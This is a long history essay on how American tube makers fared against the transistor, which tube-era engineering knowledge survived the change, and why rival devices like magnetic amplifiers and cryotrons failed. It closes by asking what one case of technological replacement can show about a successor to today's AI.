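Tushman and Anderson call an innovation "competence-destroying" if it makes an organisation's existing knowledge and skills obsolete. Langlois and Steinmueller argue that the transistor did this only to the part of a company that made tubes, and that it added to the abilities of the company as a whole. RCA and General Electric also made the radios, televisions and military equipment that used amplifying devices, and a better device improved those products. Much of the transistor work at such companies took place in big research laboratories that resembled Bell Labs.

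Even tube divisions could develop semiconductors. Raytheon's receiving tube division developed the germanium transistors for hearing aids, while a separate research division worked on silicon. The company's sales staff sold germanium diodes to television manufacturers alongside receiving tubes and picture tubes. A 1950 Raytheon data sheet listed its semiconductors under the title "Tube Characteristics".

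The timing also fits badly with the idea that the tube makers' main problem was a lack of semiconductor skills. That lack should have hurt them most at the beginning, when the transistor was least familiar, but they held five of the top ten places in 1955 and three of the top five in 1960. Most of their decline came afterward, when they had been making transistors for about a decade.

By then a second change was making the tube makers' newer skills obsolete. They had learned to make germanium transistors one at a time, and the planar process made silicon transistors in batches. Langlois and Steinmueller say that it made most of the production lines that the armed forces had helped to pay for obsolete. The Army's early contracts for research and pilot production lines had gone to Western Electric, General Electric, Raytheon, RCA and Sylvania, so the tube makers had much of this equipment.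 But the planar process hurt Hughes, Transitron and Clevite just as much, and they had never depended on receiving tubes. The change is therefore better evidence that experience with one kind of transistor can become obsolete than that experience with tubes was a handicap.

Some tube makers did learn the new methods. Lake names Philco as one of two companies behind an early family of integrated logic circuits in 1962, and Sylvania as one of four behind a faster family, transistor-transistor logic, in 1964. Sylvania had helped to develop a good product, but a year later it was not among Mackintosh's top ten sellers.

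### Did they protect their tube sales?

A company with a profitable old product has a reason to delay a new one. Suppose a tube maker earns 20 cents on each tube and could earn 50 cents on a transistor that replaces it. A newcomer gains 50 cents from each transistor it sells, but the tube maker gains only 30 because it loses the sale of a tube. A tube maker with no competition in transistors would therefore have less reason to hurry than a newcomer in the same position.

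But if competitors can sell the transistor too, the tube maker loses the tube sale whatever it does, and it gains the full 50 cents by making the transistor itself. The tube makers were in this position from the start, because AT&T's licences let dozens of companies make transistors.

Raytheon seems to have reasoned this way. After seeing the transistor demonstrated in July 1948, Norman Krim wrote a report for the company predicting that tubes would become obsolete. He proposed a crash programme to make germanium devices for hearing aids, a market that Raytheon's miniature tubes dominated. Six decades later, Krim told Burgess that he had gone into semiconductors to protect those very profitable sales. The company moved quickly in 1948 and gave its tube customers a transistor before anyone else could, which supports his account, though people tend to remember their decisions as wiser than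 they were.

Other tube makers might have been more cautious than Raytheon. Langlois and Steinmueller argue that Japanese tube makers had less to lose in moving to transistors because they were much smaller, which implies that American companies had more reason to hesitate. This argument from incentives is hard to reconcile with the American tube makers' early start and heavy spending on research. It is more plausible that, with tube sales still rising in the mid-1950s, a company could take transistors seriously without treating them as urgent.

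### Did management pay enough attention?

Langlois and Steinmueller favour an explanation from a 1980 study by Wilson, Ashton and Egan. The new leaders were either specialised start-ups or companies such as Texas Instruments, Motorola and Fairchild, where semiconductors dominated the whole firm's strategy. At RCA or General Electric, the semiconductor division was a small part of a very large business. It got less of senior management's time and had less freedom to act on its own.

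The sales figures make this believable. Companies in the established group averaged about $17 million each in semiconductor sales in 1959. General Transistor's founder would have been very pleased with sales of that size, but they were minor for a company as large as General Electric.

Adam Sheckler, an engineer at General Electric, recalled in 2004 that management told his group to teach Raytheon, a direct competitor, how to make alloy-junction transistors. General Electric had invented this type, the most promising transistor of 1951, but Sheckler believed that management valued the work so little that it traded the knowledge for some radar data. The trade may have been less careless than it seemed to him, because big electronics companies routinely exchanged rights to whole collections of patents. Burgess quotes Raytheon's head of research, Ivan Getting, describing how he settled such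 a deal with RCA each year over dinner and several drinks.

Raytheon shows that a company's early interest in transistors could fade. In 1951 it set aside $2 million for junction transistors, a large sum for the company, and its president flew to General Electric's plant to see the new device. But Raytheon's main business was radar and, increasingly, guided missiles. Burgess notes that histories of the company scarcely mention semiconductors. Raytheon could leave the transistor market in 1962 and still prosper, whereas Transitron had to keep trying.

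A weakness of this explanation is that success also attracts managers' attention. Semiconductors dominated strategy at Texas Instruments partly because they had sold so well. If they had failed, the company's managers would have turned to something else, and a later historian might have blamed the failure on their lack of interest. Separating cause from effect would require knowing how much time and freedom each company gave its semiconductor managers before the results were known. The explanation is probably partly right, but most of the evidence for it comes from comparing winners with losers afterward.

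### Did government contracts lead them astray?

In 1959 the government paid for 32% of the established group's semiconductor research, compared with 12% of the newer firms'. Some of this work had no lasting result. RCA was the main contractor for the Army's Micromodule, and Westinghouse assigned about 50 professionals to the Air Force's "molecular electronics". Langlois and Steinmueller suggest that these projects may have helped put both companies behind in integrated circuits by occupying people who could have done more useful work.

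But RCA, which took on one of the largest of these projects, was the one tube maker that stayed in the top ten, and Westinghouse had already dropped out by 1960. Kleiman, whose 1966 study supplies the figure of 50 professionals, suggests that Westinghouse accepted the project partly because it had less to give up than a leader such as Texas Instruments or Fairchild, which would have been reluctant to take its best people off a successful transistor business. On this view, the contracts were partly a result of a weak position.

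### Did their best people leave?

Departing employees spread semiconductor skills, and no company could stop it. William Shockley left Bell Labs to start a company near San Francisco. It never succeeded commercially, and in 1957 eight of his staff, including Jean Hoerni and Robert Noyce, left to found the semiconductor division of Fairchild Camera and Instrument. By 1968 Noyce and others had left Fairchild to start another generation of companies. Many of these new firms settled near each other, which made it easier to find experienced staff and suppliers and so made it easier for the next group to leave.

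But most of the famous departures were from Bell Labs, Shockley's company and Fairchild, none of which sold receiving tubes on the open market. Tube makers lost people too. Raytheon hired Lowell Pelfrey away from Sylvania for what he knew about semiconductors, but that only moved knowledge from one tube maker to another. In a clearer case, the Computer History Museum records that four employees of Philco's microelectronics subsidiary founded American Micro Systems in 1966 to make MOS integrated circuits. By 1975 their company was tenth in Mackintosh's ranking, and Philco was no longer on it.

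A company could survive losing staff. Fairchild lost some of its founders and was still the second-largest American merchant producer of integrated circuits in 1975. But the departures created more competitors, so even a large company that kept most of its engineers could face half a dozen firms started by engineers from other companies.

### Europe and Japan

In Europe and Japan, by contrast, large, established electronics firms, including former tube makers, remained the main producers of transistors through the 1950s and 1960s. So being a big, diversified tube maker was not enough to cause failure.

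European firms mostly made germanium transistors to replace tubes in consumer and industrial equipment, and they were competitive in these until at least 1964. Demand from computer makers and the armed forces was much lower in Europe than in the United States, and "Buy American" rules largely kept European firms out of American military and space contracts. European firms also tended to see transistors as parts for their own equipment. They usually sought licences from American companies like themselves, and hardly ever from specialists such as Texas Instruments or Fairchild.

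This worked while most transistors were made of germanium. In the early 1960s the largest firms, including Philips and Siemens, were reluctant to give germanium up, and European equipment makers later depended on foreign suppliers for silicon transistors and integrated circuits. American companies eventually supplied between 50 and 70% of the European semiconductor market, through imports or their own European factories. In Britain, Morris found, foreign multinationals dominated almost from the start. British firms retreated into specialised devices for a military market that was too small to pay for mass production. Europe's established companies kept their place longer than their American counterparts, partly because they had fewer specialised rivals at home, but they also fell behind in the end.

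Japan started in much the same way. In 1957 and 1958 about two thirds of its transistors went into radios, and it exported more semiconductors than it imported from 1956 to 1968. Concentrating on germanium became a problem there too. From 1961, as silicon took over, Japanese imports of transistors grew by 45% a year.

Japanese companies responded differently, taking licences from Texas Instruments and Fairchild as well as from the big American electronics firms, and competing hard with one another. They were also well protected. The government effectively barred foreign companies from investing in Japan, and the state telephone monopoly bought from only four main suppliers: NEC, Fujitsu, Hitachi and Oki. Few newcomers other than Sony managed to enter the market. Japanese firms typically supplied about 90% of their home market.

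According to Morris, Texas Instruments was the world's largest semiconductor maker from 1957 until 1985, when NEC overtook it. NEC was a large telephone-equipment company that had also made tubes. So an established, diversified firm could come to lead the semiconductor industry, although NEC needed almost thirty years and a protected market to do so.

The comparison suggests that customers were an important part of the explanation. In all three regions, the old companies were strongest in transistors for radios and other consumer goods, where they already had customers or made the finished product themselves. But in the United States, missile and computer makers wanted fast, reliable silicon devices and would pay well for them. These buyers had little reason to prefer a company for having made good radio tubes, and new firms grew up serving them. Silicon and the integrated circuit then spread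 from those uses into nearly everything else. The tube makers that had done well in consumer transistors had led in the part of the market that mattered less for the next technology.

This explanation is compatible with the others. For example, managers at a company that makes its profits from televisions are likely to focus on televisions. But unlike the others, this one explains why American tube makers did well for a decade before they declined, and why similar companies in Europe had trouble at the same point, when silicon replaced germanium.

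### Leaving transistors before tubes

The major American tube makers survived the arrival of the transistor. In November 1974 General Electric, RCA and GTE Sylvania still made more than 95% of American receiving tubes, according to the United States Tariff Commission. They competed strongly on price and bought partly assembled tubes from their own affiliates in Brazil, Mexico and Singapore. RCA was closing its tube operations in Woodbridge, New Jersey, and moving the work to its plant in Harrison, New Jersey. The business was shrinking, but tube shipments in 1973 were still worth $152 million. If the three companies accounted for 95% of that amount, they averaged about $48 million each.

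Several tube makers gave up semiconductors before they gave up tubes. Raytheon decided to withdraw in 1962. Ford, which had bought Philco in 1961, dropped its semiconductor operations in 1971. General Electric closed its transistor and diode plant in Buffalo, New York, in December 1972, when semiconductor producers could not keep up with rising demand. The company was still making vacuum tubes at the time. It had also set up semiconductor production abroad, so the closure was partly a relocation.

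## How much of tube engineering carried over

Most tube makers lost their lead, but much of tube engineering stayed in use. Specialists who had spent the 1940s perfecting cathode coatings had few skills that a transistor factory could use. Amplifier designers needed a few months to learn new circuits, and computer planners could still use most of what they knew. In Tushman and Anderson's terms, the transistor was competence-destroying for cathode specialists, meaning that it made their skills obsolete, but hardly at all for computer planners.

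### Inside the device

A receiving tube's cathode was usually a nickel sleeve coated with oxides of barium and strontium. Traces of other elements in the nickel affected how many electrons the coating gave off and how long it lasted, so tube makers developed detailed chemical knowledge of alloys, coatings and heating schedules. Neither this knowledge nor skill in designing and winding grids helped anyone make a transistor.

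Some knowledge of tube engineering was recent. IBM's *14K Days* (1984), a history of the company's laboratory in Poughkeepsie, New York, describes the 604, a 1948 calculator with more than 1,400 tubes. Planners expected a market for about 75, but IBM delivered more than 5,600. Orders on that scale gave tube makers a reason to make better tubes, which made larger computers practical. About ten years later, designers of new computers no longer needed the better tubes.

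Tube testing and repair declined more slowly. A radio repairman could pull out a suspect tube, try it in a tester and plug in a new one. Manufacturers usually soldered transistors in, so he had to find faults by measuring voltages around the circuit. The old skills remained useful where tube equipment was still running, and customers were still using more than 400 of the 604s in 1975. Makers of microwave and picture tubes also continued to need cathode chemistry, though they employed far fewer people than the receiving-tube business had.

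Some tube physics also applied to transistors. Tube designers knew, for example, that a device stops amplifying when electrons take too long to cross it. But their equations for the electrons' motion no longer applied. In a vacuum, 100 volts accelerates an electron to about 5,900 kilometres per second. In *The Transistor*, a talk given in Chicago in January 1952, the Motorola engineer John Doremus put the speed of electrons in germanium at 3,700 centimetres per second for each volt per centimetre, so a field of 100 volts per centimetre moves them at only 3.7 kilometres per second. They are slower because they keep colliding with irregularities in the crystal. Tube theory also did not cover holes, the missing electrons that act as positive charges in a semiconductor.

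The theory of how hot electrons escape from a cathode did carry over. An electron needs enough energy to cross a barrier at the cathode's surface. In 1942 the physicist Hans Bethe applied the same reasoning to the contact between a metal and a semiconductor in radar detectors. Most circuit designers did not need this theory. Doremus told his audience that they could work from the transistor's measured behaviour without going back to the basic physics.

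### From tube plants to semiconductor plants

The historian Christophe Lécuyer traced the links between the tube and semiconductor industries around San Francisco in *Making Silicon Valley* (2006). The region's tube firms, such as Eitel-McCullough, Litton and Varian, mostly made power and microwave tubes for the armed forces. Kenneth Flamm, who reviewed the book in *Issues in Science and Technology* (*From tubes to chips*), was persuaded that the materials and equipment developed for tubes became the foundation for making semiconductors there in the 1950s and 1960s. The Computer History Museum's *Becoming Silicon Valley, 1945-1960* says the tube makers' skilled workers and supply chains carried over too.

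Vacuum skills carried over most directly. Semiconductor makers commonly formed the aluminium connections on a wafer by evaporating the metal in a vacuum chamber and letting it condense on the surface. This required pumps, gauges, leak detectors and people who could use them, all of which tube plants already had.

Glass skills carried over in a smaller way. When a transistor is housed in a metal can, its wires have to pass through the metal without touching it or letting in moisture. Makers sealed each wire in glass, which cracks unless the glass and the metal expand by nearly the same amount when heated. Westinghouse had developed a suitable alloy, Kovar, for sealing tubes in the 1930s, and transistor makers used it too.

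Tube workers also kept dust, lint and fingerprints off their parts, because contamination could spoil a cathode. The habit was useful, but semiconductors needed a much higher standard. Specks inside a sealed can could ruin Fairchild's mesa transistors, and germanium had to be far purer than anything in a tube.

Varian later applied such skills to ion implantation, which adds impurities to silicon by firing charged atoms at it. According to the Computer History Museum, Varian became a major company in this field after 1960. An implanter accelerates the atoms with a high voltage and steers the beam with magnets, all inside a vacuum. Varian's klystrons had done much the same with electrons. Implanters are among several machines for making transistors that need a vacuum.

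The importance of this inheritance is less certain. Flamm criticises Lécuyer for mentioning Texas Instruments, Motorola, IBM and Bell Labs only in passing. Texas Instruments, for years the largest merchant producer of semiconductors, was based in Dallas, far from the San Francisco tube firms. Nearby tube makers probably helped Fairchild and its neighbours start quickly, but a semiconductor company could succeed without them.

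### Exchanging voltage and current

A triode's grid takes almost no current, so designers thought of its input as a voltage. A point-contact transistor has such a low input resistance that thinking of its input as a current made more sense. In 1951 R. L. Wallace and Gordon Raisbeck of Bell Labs based a design method on this difference. They noticed that graphs of the transistor's behaviour looked much like a triode's with voltage and current exchanged, so a designer could start from a proven tube circuit and exchange the two throughout.

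Two circuits related in this way are called duals. To convert one into the other, the designer picks a scaling resistance, R₀. A voltage V in the tube circuit becomes a current V/R₀ in the transistor circuit, and a current I becomes a voltage R₀I. Series connections become parallel ones, and vice versa. A resistance R becomes R₀²/R, a capacitor becomes an inductor, and a constant-voltage supply becomes a constant-current supply.

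A tube's transconductance, gm, is the change in its output current for each volt of input. The transistor's counterpart is its transresistance, rm, the change in output voltage for each ampere of input. The two are related by

rm = R₀²gm

In the earlier triode example, the anode current flows through a 10,000-ohm resistor. One volt on the grid changes that current by 2 milliamperes, so the transconductance is 0.002 amperes per volt. Doremus lists a transresistance of 32,000 ohms for the type 1729, a point-contact transistor made by Western Electric. R₀ must therefore be the square root of 32,000/0.002, which is 4,000 ohms.

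| | Tube circuit | Transistor dual |
|---|---|---|
| Input signal | 1 volt | 0.25 milliamperes |
| What the device produces | 2 milliamperes | 8 volts |
| Load resistor | 10,000 ohms | 1,600 ohms |
| Output signal | 20 volts | 5 milliamperes |
| Gain | 20 times the voltage | 20 times the current |

If the devices' internal resistance is ignored, the transistor circuit amplifies current exactly as well as the tube circuit amplifies voltage. But the type 1729 had about 15,000 ohms in series with its output, so the 8 volts must drive current through 16,600 ohms instead of 1,600. This reduces the output to 0.48 milliamperes and the gain to 1.9.

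The true dual of this transistor is a tube that can multiply a voltage by only about 2, while ordinary triodes could multiply it by 20 to 100, so the method isn't at fault here. The result fits Doremus's figure of 6 to 8 decibels of gain for each directly connected stage, which means multiplying the current by 2 to 2.5. The designer had to put a transformer between stages to get 20 to 30 decibels.

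The junction transistor was a worse fit for duality. Its collector current is slightly smaller than its emitter current, by a factor of 0.98 in Doremus's example, so a chain of directly connected stages with the input at the emitter would weaken the signal. Designers got around this by feeding the signal into the base instead. The base current is the small difference between the other two, so the current gain is 0.98/0.02, or 49. In this arrangement the base corresponds to the grid, the emitter to the cathode and the collector to the anode, without exchanging voltage and current. Elektor's *tube to transistor 1960s era tech* describes the basic transistor amplifiers as designed by analogy with tube circuits. This simpler analogy suited the junction transistor, which became the dominant type, and duality became less important.

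Duality had other limits. The dual of an ordinary battery is one that supplies constant current, which nobody sold. Designers imitated it by putting a large resistor in series with an ordinary battery, and Doremus estimated that this wasted 80% of the power. Only circuits that can be drawn flat without crossing wires have duals. The method also covers only voltages and currents, so it doesn't predict problems with heat.

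Even when engineers successfully converted a tube circuit to transistors, they had to change its other parts. Designers often connect two stages with a capacitor, which has to be larger when the next stage has a lower input resistance. Passing a 50-hertz signal into a tube stage with an input resistance of 500,000 ohms takes about 0.006 microfarads. A transistor stage with 2,500 ohms, within the range Doremus gives, needs about 1.3 microfarads, or 200 times as much. Doremus complained that suitable capacitors were not yet small, cheap or reliable.

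The idea of duality predates the 1951 method and probably gave the transistor its name. According to PBS's *Naming The Transistor* (1999), Walter Brattain asked his colleague John Pierce for suggestions in May 1948. Pierce reasoned that the tube had transconductance, so the new device should have transresistance. He proposed "transistor" to match "varistor" and "thermistor", the names of two recent components. Pierce's paper *The naming of the transistor* (1998) gives the same account.

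But a Bell Labs memo from that month, quoted in the Linda Hall Library's *The Transistor*, derives the name from "transconductance" or "transfer" and "varistor". Doremus had heard that it came from "transit resistor". The memo was written while the name was being chosen, whereas Pierce was recalling it decades later. Still, the memo was a ballot asking staff to choose among several names, and whoever wrote it may have guessed at Pierce's reasons.

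### Where tube habits misled designers

Temperature caused some of the worst trouble. A tube designer could set the current by putting a fixed voltage on the grid. A fixed voltage on a transistor's base lets the current rise as the transistor warms, because the voltage needed for a given current falls by about 2 millivolts per degree. A rise of 20 °C therefore acts like an extra 40 millivolts. The current doubles with about every 18 millivolts, so it grows to nearly five times its original value. The extra current heats the transistor further, which raises the current again and can eventually destroy the transistor.

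Germanium transistors also leak, and the leakage roughly doubles every 10 °C. A transistor that leaks 5 microamperes at 25 °C would leak about 40 at 55 °C. In the usual amplifier connection, with a gain of 49, this adds 2 milliamperes to the collector current. A stage designed for a collector current of one milliampere would no longer work.

The standard fix was a resistor between the emitter and ground. When the transistor's current rises, so does the voltage across the resistor, which leaves less voltage between base and emitter and brings the current back down. Tube designers had long put a resistor in the same position, below the cathode, to set the grid voltage, but they had to learn how much more transistor circuits depended on it.

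Other differences were easier to learn but could still cause mistakes. According to Elektor, a tube at its normal supply voltages conducts unless the grid voltage stops it, while a transistor stays off until its base receives a suitable voltage. Transistors also come in two types, n-p-n and p-n-p, which need supplies of opposite polarity, whereas tubes come in only one polarity because a cathode emits only electrons.

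Experience with tubes hardly prepared engineers for one problem in transistor switching circuits. A transistor that is fully on fills with charge, and when switched off, it keeps conducting until the charge clears. Logue (1970), in *Interview TC-68 in the IBM Oral History of Computer Technology*, recalled noticing this within a week or two of taking over IBM's transistor circuit group around December 1952. He soon invented a circuit that kept the transistor from turning fully on.

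In 1956 Logue's group took the idea further for Stretch, a very large computer that IBM was building for the Los Alamos laboratory. Its current-switch circuit steered a steady current down one path or another, so no transistor filled with charge. The circuit used n-p-n and p-n-p transistors together, which no tube circuit could have copied. Before his group had finished the circuit or anyone had settled the design of the transistor, Logue promised the computer's designers a delay of 20 billionths of a second per stage.

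Paul McGowan of the amplifier maker PS Audio writes that early audio engineers did little more than replace tubes with transistors, and singles out a circuit with transformers between its stages and at its output. He sells amplifiers and is writing with hindsight, and Doremus's figures show a good reason for the transformers between stages. The output transformer is a better example of designers following habit. Tube amplifiers needed one because a tube's output resistance is usually thousands of ohms, while a loudspeaker's resistance is only a few ohms. Transistors could drive the loudspeaker directly, and later designers left the transformer out.

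### Theory that needed no translation

Some of the most useful tube-era knowledge did not depend on tubes at all. In 1927 Harold Black of Bell Labs invented the negative-feedback amplifier, which subtracts a fraction of its output from its input. If the amplifier alone has a gain of A and the fraction is β, the gain with feedback is

A/(1 + Aβ)

With β at 0.01, feedback reduces an amplifier's gain from 10,000 to 99.0. If the amplifier's own gain then falls by half, to 5,000, the overall gain falls only to 98.0. Black wanted to reduce the distortion that imperfect tubes caused in telephone amplifiers. Transistors of the same type varied even more than tubes and distorted larger signals badly, so their users needed feedback at least as much.

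Feedback can also make an amplifier oscillate. In 1932, Black's colleague Harry Nyquist worked out how to predict this from how the signal's strength and timing change as it travels around the feedback loop. An engineer has to measure those changes again for a transistor amplifier, but Nyquist's test is the same.

Switching logic had already survived one change of device. In 1937 Claude Shannon, then a student at MIT, showed that the algebra of true and false statements could describe circuits of relays, which are electrically operated mechanical switches. Engineers used the same algebra for tubes and then for transistors. In 1948, shortly after Bell Labs announced the transistor, Shannon published his theory of information there. It gives the highest rate at which a channel can carry data without error as

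C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

where B is the range of frequencies the channel carries and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. A telephone line with a range of 3,000 hertz and a ratio of 1,000 can carry about 30,000 binary digits a second. Better amplifiers can improve the ratio, but the formula stays the same.

### IBM's 709 and 7090

IBM built nearly the same computer twice, first with tubes and then with transistors. Early in 1958, the project to build the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a radar network, asked for bids on several large, fast computers and ruled out tubes. According to IBM, the company won by offering to deliver its tube computer, the 709, almost at once, so that programmers could begin writing and testing, and a logically compatible transistor computer a little over a year later. This plan worked because a program depends on the instructions a computer accepts,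 whatever devices carry them out. IBM delivered the first two transistor machines, called the 7090, in November 1959.

IBM kept the 709's word length of 36 binary digits, its basic instruction formats and its ways of representing numbers. The engineers redesigned the memory, the circuits and the cards that held them, and added a new unit to coordinate the flow of data in and out. The finished computer had about 50,000 transistors, 125,000 resistors and more than 20 miles of wire.

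The 7090 was about six times as fast as the 709 and rented for half the price, so a customer got roughly twelve times as much computing per dollar. Transistors were part of the reason, and faster memory was another. Both computers stored data in tiny magnetic rings, but the 709's memory took 12 microseconds per cycle and the 7090's took 2.18, which is 5.5 times as fast. Most instructions use the memory at least once, so a computer with faster circuits and the old memory would have spent much of its time waiting. Tube circuits, in turn, might not have kept up with the new memory.

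The 7090 borrowed heavily from Stretch, including its memory and type of transistor. IBM estimates that without Stretch, the 7090 might have come two years later. The two projects also competed for parts. When Stephen Dunwell, the head of Stretch, flew back from Texas Instruments with a pocketful of scarce transistors, the laboratory's director took them and gave them to the 7090 team.

Stretch did require some new knowledge of system design. The computer was too big for engineers to track with hand-drawn circuits and tables, so they spent about a year and a half and several million dollars developing ways to use computers in the design. They needed these methods more because of the number of parts than because of the transistor itself, although a tube computer of that size would hardly have been practical.

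IBM had already decided to give up tubes. History of Information quotes a 1957 company policy that called for solid-state circuits in all machine development and barred new commercial products making "primary use of tube circuitry". IBM had announced the tube-based 709 that January and delivered it in 1958. The policy mattered because product managers had been free to choose their own components, and those with deadlines had good reason to stay with tubes. It forced them to use a technology that IBM's engineers already knew how to handle.

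When IBM moved from its 705 tube computer to transistor machines, customers' programs could carry over as long as the architecture stayed compatible. The 7070, the transistor computer IBM first meant as the 705's successor, could not run 705 programs because its new architecture organised data differently. IBM expected customers to convert willingly, but some had invested heavily in their programs and refused. So the company built another transistor computer, the 7080, which ran 705 programs in a sixth of the time.

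Engineers at MIT also kept a computer's plan and changed its parts. According to the Computer History Museum, their TX-0 followed the pattern of the tube-based Whirlwind but used more than 3,000 transistors.

### Retraining the engineers

Bell Labs taught other companies how to make transistors, but many more engineers needed to learn how to use them. Logue, a former professor of electrical engineering, joined IBM in 1951 to work on a tube computer. He knew nothing about transistors when the company put him in charge of its transistor circuit group, so he read what he could and built circuits. By June 1953 the group had a working family of junction-transistor logic circuits.

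That summer IBM asked him to train 28 engineers in transistors and magnetic memory. They spent three weeks in the classroom and six in the laboratory, and split into six groups that each planned a machine on paper. IBM then built three of the six, including a transistor version of the 604 calculator. Logue says these machines demonstrated most of the ideas behind the 7000 series, though not the current-switch circuit. Nine weeks was enough partly because the students already knew what a calculator had to do and only had to learn a new way to build one.

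The training continued on the job. In January 1955 Logue's group grew from about six people to eighteen, and none of the twelve newcomers knew anything about transistor circuits. Other engineers needed a manual of standard circuits within about two months, and the group produced a crude one with only a handful of sample transistors to work from. This work led to the 608 calculator, which IBM announced in 1955. It had more than 3,000 transistors and needed a tenth of the power of comparable tube machines.

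Logue credits his group with letting IBM switch to transistors without major disruption. He was summing up his own career for a company history, but how quickly IBM produced the 7090 supports his claim. IBM had done something similar when it introduced its first large tube computer, the 701, and trained about 20 people to help field engineers move from electromechanical machines to electronic ones.

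Engineers at smaller companies often had to teach themselves, and managers had to persuade their superiors that the effort was worthwhile. Rowe's *Electrical engineering in the 1960s* gives the example of Herbert Pollack, an engineering manager at Polarad Electronics, which made microwave test equipment in New York.

People who had changed technologies once were not quick to do it again. When Logue joined IBM's components division in January 1964, he was surprised to find that nobody was working on integrated circuits and that most of his new staff opposed them as a threat to IBM's own hybrid method, which built each circuit on a small ceramic module from separate transistors, diodes and printed resistors. Four months earlier, Robert Henle, who had designed IBM's first junction-transistor logic circuits, had argued that integrated circuits could never compete with the hybrid method. By autumn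 1964, Henle had chosen integrated-circuit memory as his own research project.

### Which knowledge lasted

These cases suggest that knowledge of what a device must do lasts longer than knowledge of how it does it. Feedback theory and the 709's instruction set describe what an amplifier or a computer has to do, and they carried over almost unchanged. Cathode chemistry explains how a tube produces electrons, and transistor makers had no use for it. Circuit design involves both kinds of knowledge, and it carried over with a lot of adaptation.

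But the rule has exceptions in both directions. The skills of pumping air out of a chamber and sealing wires into glass are clearly knowledge of how, but they carried over because making transistors happened to involve the same tasks.

Other knowledge depended on tubes, although it seemed to be about the purpose of a circuit. Designers of tube computers learned to use as few tubes as possible, because each one added cost, heat and another possible failure. SEAC, for example, used diodes for much of its logic. On an integrated circuit, however, a transistor can take up less space than a resistor or a capacitor, so a good designer may add transistors to avoid other parts.

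A more accurate rule is that knowledge survives if the new technology still has the problem that the knowledge solves, but this is harder to apply in advance. In 1950 anyone could see that a transistor had no cathode and that cathode specialists might lose work. The demand for vacuum specialists would have been much harder to foresee, because it depended on manufacturing methods that nobody had yet developed.

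## What one case of replacement can prove

The history of the vacuum tube could support three claims about a successor to today's AI: that a new method can replace a dominant one, that such a replacement is likely, and that a replacement under similar conditions would go much as the tube's did. These claims are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence.

One case is enough to show that a dominant technology can be replaced. In 1945 the vacuum tube had four decades of improvement behind it and large companies depended on it, yet by about 1960 designers had almost stopped using it in new computers. A technology is therefore not safe just because it is dominant, profitable and still improving. But this doesn't show that today's AI will be replaced. The transistor succeeded because of the physics of semiconductors, which has no bearing on whether a better method than the transformer,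 or than deep learning, exists.

### Estimating the odds from one success

Suppose one person believes that 5% of serious challengers to a dominant technology succeed, and another believes that 50% do. If they pick a challenger at random and it succeeded, the result favours the higher figure by ten to one. But the transistor isn't a random pick, because it is famous for having succeeded. Someone looking for a well-known replacement will find one whether the true figure is 5% or 50%, so finding one favours neither figure.

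Estimating the odds of replacement would require a list of challengers made before anyone knew how they would do. For computers in the early 1950s, that list would have been fairly long. According to *The Transistor*, a chapter in an online history of computer communications, the American government also paid for research on gas-filled switching tubes, miniature neon tubes and magnetic amplifiers.

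### Challengers that lost

A magnetic amplifier is a ring of easily magnetised metal with two coils of wire around it. Alternating current in the main coil keeps changing the ring's magnetism, which produces a voltage that holds the current back. A small steady current in the control coil can magnetise the ring so fully that its magnetism stops changing, and the main current then flows freely. The device has no heater and nothing to burn out. IEEE Spectrum's *The Vacuum Tube's Forgotten Rival* traces the device's revival to a nickel-iron alloy that German engineers developed in 1943 and a US Navy laboratory learned to make by 1948.

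In 1956 the computer maker Sperry Rand announced a magnetic amplifier that worked at several megahertz and predicted that such devices would make both tubes and transistors outmoded. The prediction was reasonable. In the mid-1950s Seymour Cray, then at Sperry Rand, built two equivalent computers, one with magnetic amplifiers and one with transistors, and the magnetic one performed slightly better. The company still chose transistors for the missile-guidance computer it was planning, because by then they looked like the technology of the future.

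For its business computers, though, Sperry Rand stayed with magnetic amplifiers, and it sold hundreds of these machines. Apart from special projects, it did not introduce a transistor computer until December 1961, about two years after IBM delivered its first 7090s. *The Transistor* counts this among the reasons that Sperry Rand never regained its lead. In 1956, a smaller firm promised to deliver a magnetic-amplifier computer to the Federal Reserve Board within 15 months. The Board paid $231,800, and the project failed completely. Magnetic amplifiers were too slow for the fastest computers, and the British firm Ferranti found that transistors amplified more reliably. Interest in magnetic amplifiers faded during the 1960s.

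The cryotron promised much more. Dudley Buck, an engineer at MIT, made the first one in 1954 by winding one wire around another and cooling both until they became superconductors, which carry current without resistance. A small current in the outer wire creates a magnetic field that restores the inner wire's resistance, so the device works as a switch. The Computer History Museum describes Buck's vision of a powerful computer that would fit in one hand and use less power than a light bulb, provided that liquid helium kept it at about 4 kelvin. (The light bulb comparison presumably leaves out the refrigerator.)

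By the end of 1956 IBM had about 100 people working on superconducting computers, according to *Superconductivity at IBM*, by three of its own researchers (Gallagher, Harris and Ketchen, 2012). From 1958 America's codebreaking agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), spent 85% of the money in one phase of its fast-computing programme on this approach. But IBM's engineers could not make reliable insulating films, and some cryotrons, the superconducting switches they were building, ran up to 100 times more slowly than expected. The company gave up in early 1965, when the cryotron no longer looked cheaper or better than magnetic memory. Its engineers had at first considered it an advantage that they could make a whole circuit at once from thin films, but the project's final report blamed the failure on this requirement, because nobody could yet control the process well enough.

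IBM tried again with the Josephson junction, which is two superconductors separated by an insulating layer thin enough for electrons to pass through. The work ran from 1964 to 1983. At its peak it employed about 125 people and cost about $20 million a year, a quarter of it paid by the NSA, according to Mody (2016), *Between research and development*. Hayakawa (1986), *Josephson computer technology*, reports switching times as short as 4.2 trillionths of a second and power consumption about a thousandth that of semiconductor devices, though Hayakawa led a Japanese Josephson programme and wanted the work to continue.

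In 1980 an IBM committee estimated how far both technologies might improve over the next 15 years. It concluded that a Josephson chip might someday be three to six times as fast as a silicon chip that gave off the same heat. This sounds like a large lead, but silicon was still improving. If a challenger is r times as fast as the established device, and the established device gets faster by a fraction g each year, the lead lasts

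ln r / ln(1 + g) years

if the challenger itself does not improve. With silicon improving by 15% a year, for example, a threefold lead disappears in about 8 years and a sixfold lead in about 13. IBM would have had to develop, manufacture and sell an unfamiliar computer within that time. Twelve of the 15 members of a task force voted to cancel the project. It continued under Joseph Logue, who had once led IBM's transistor circuit group, until IBM ended it in 1983. Hayakawa gives two reasons: semiconductors had improved quickly, and IBM was struggling to design the small, fast memory that the processor needed.

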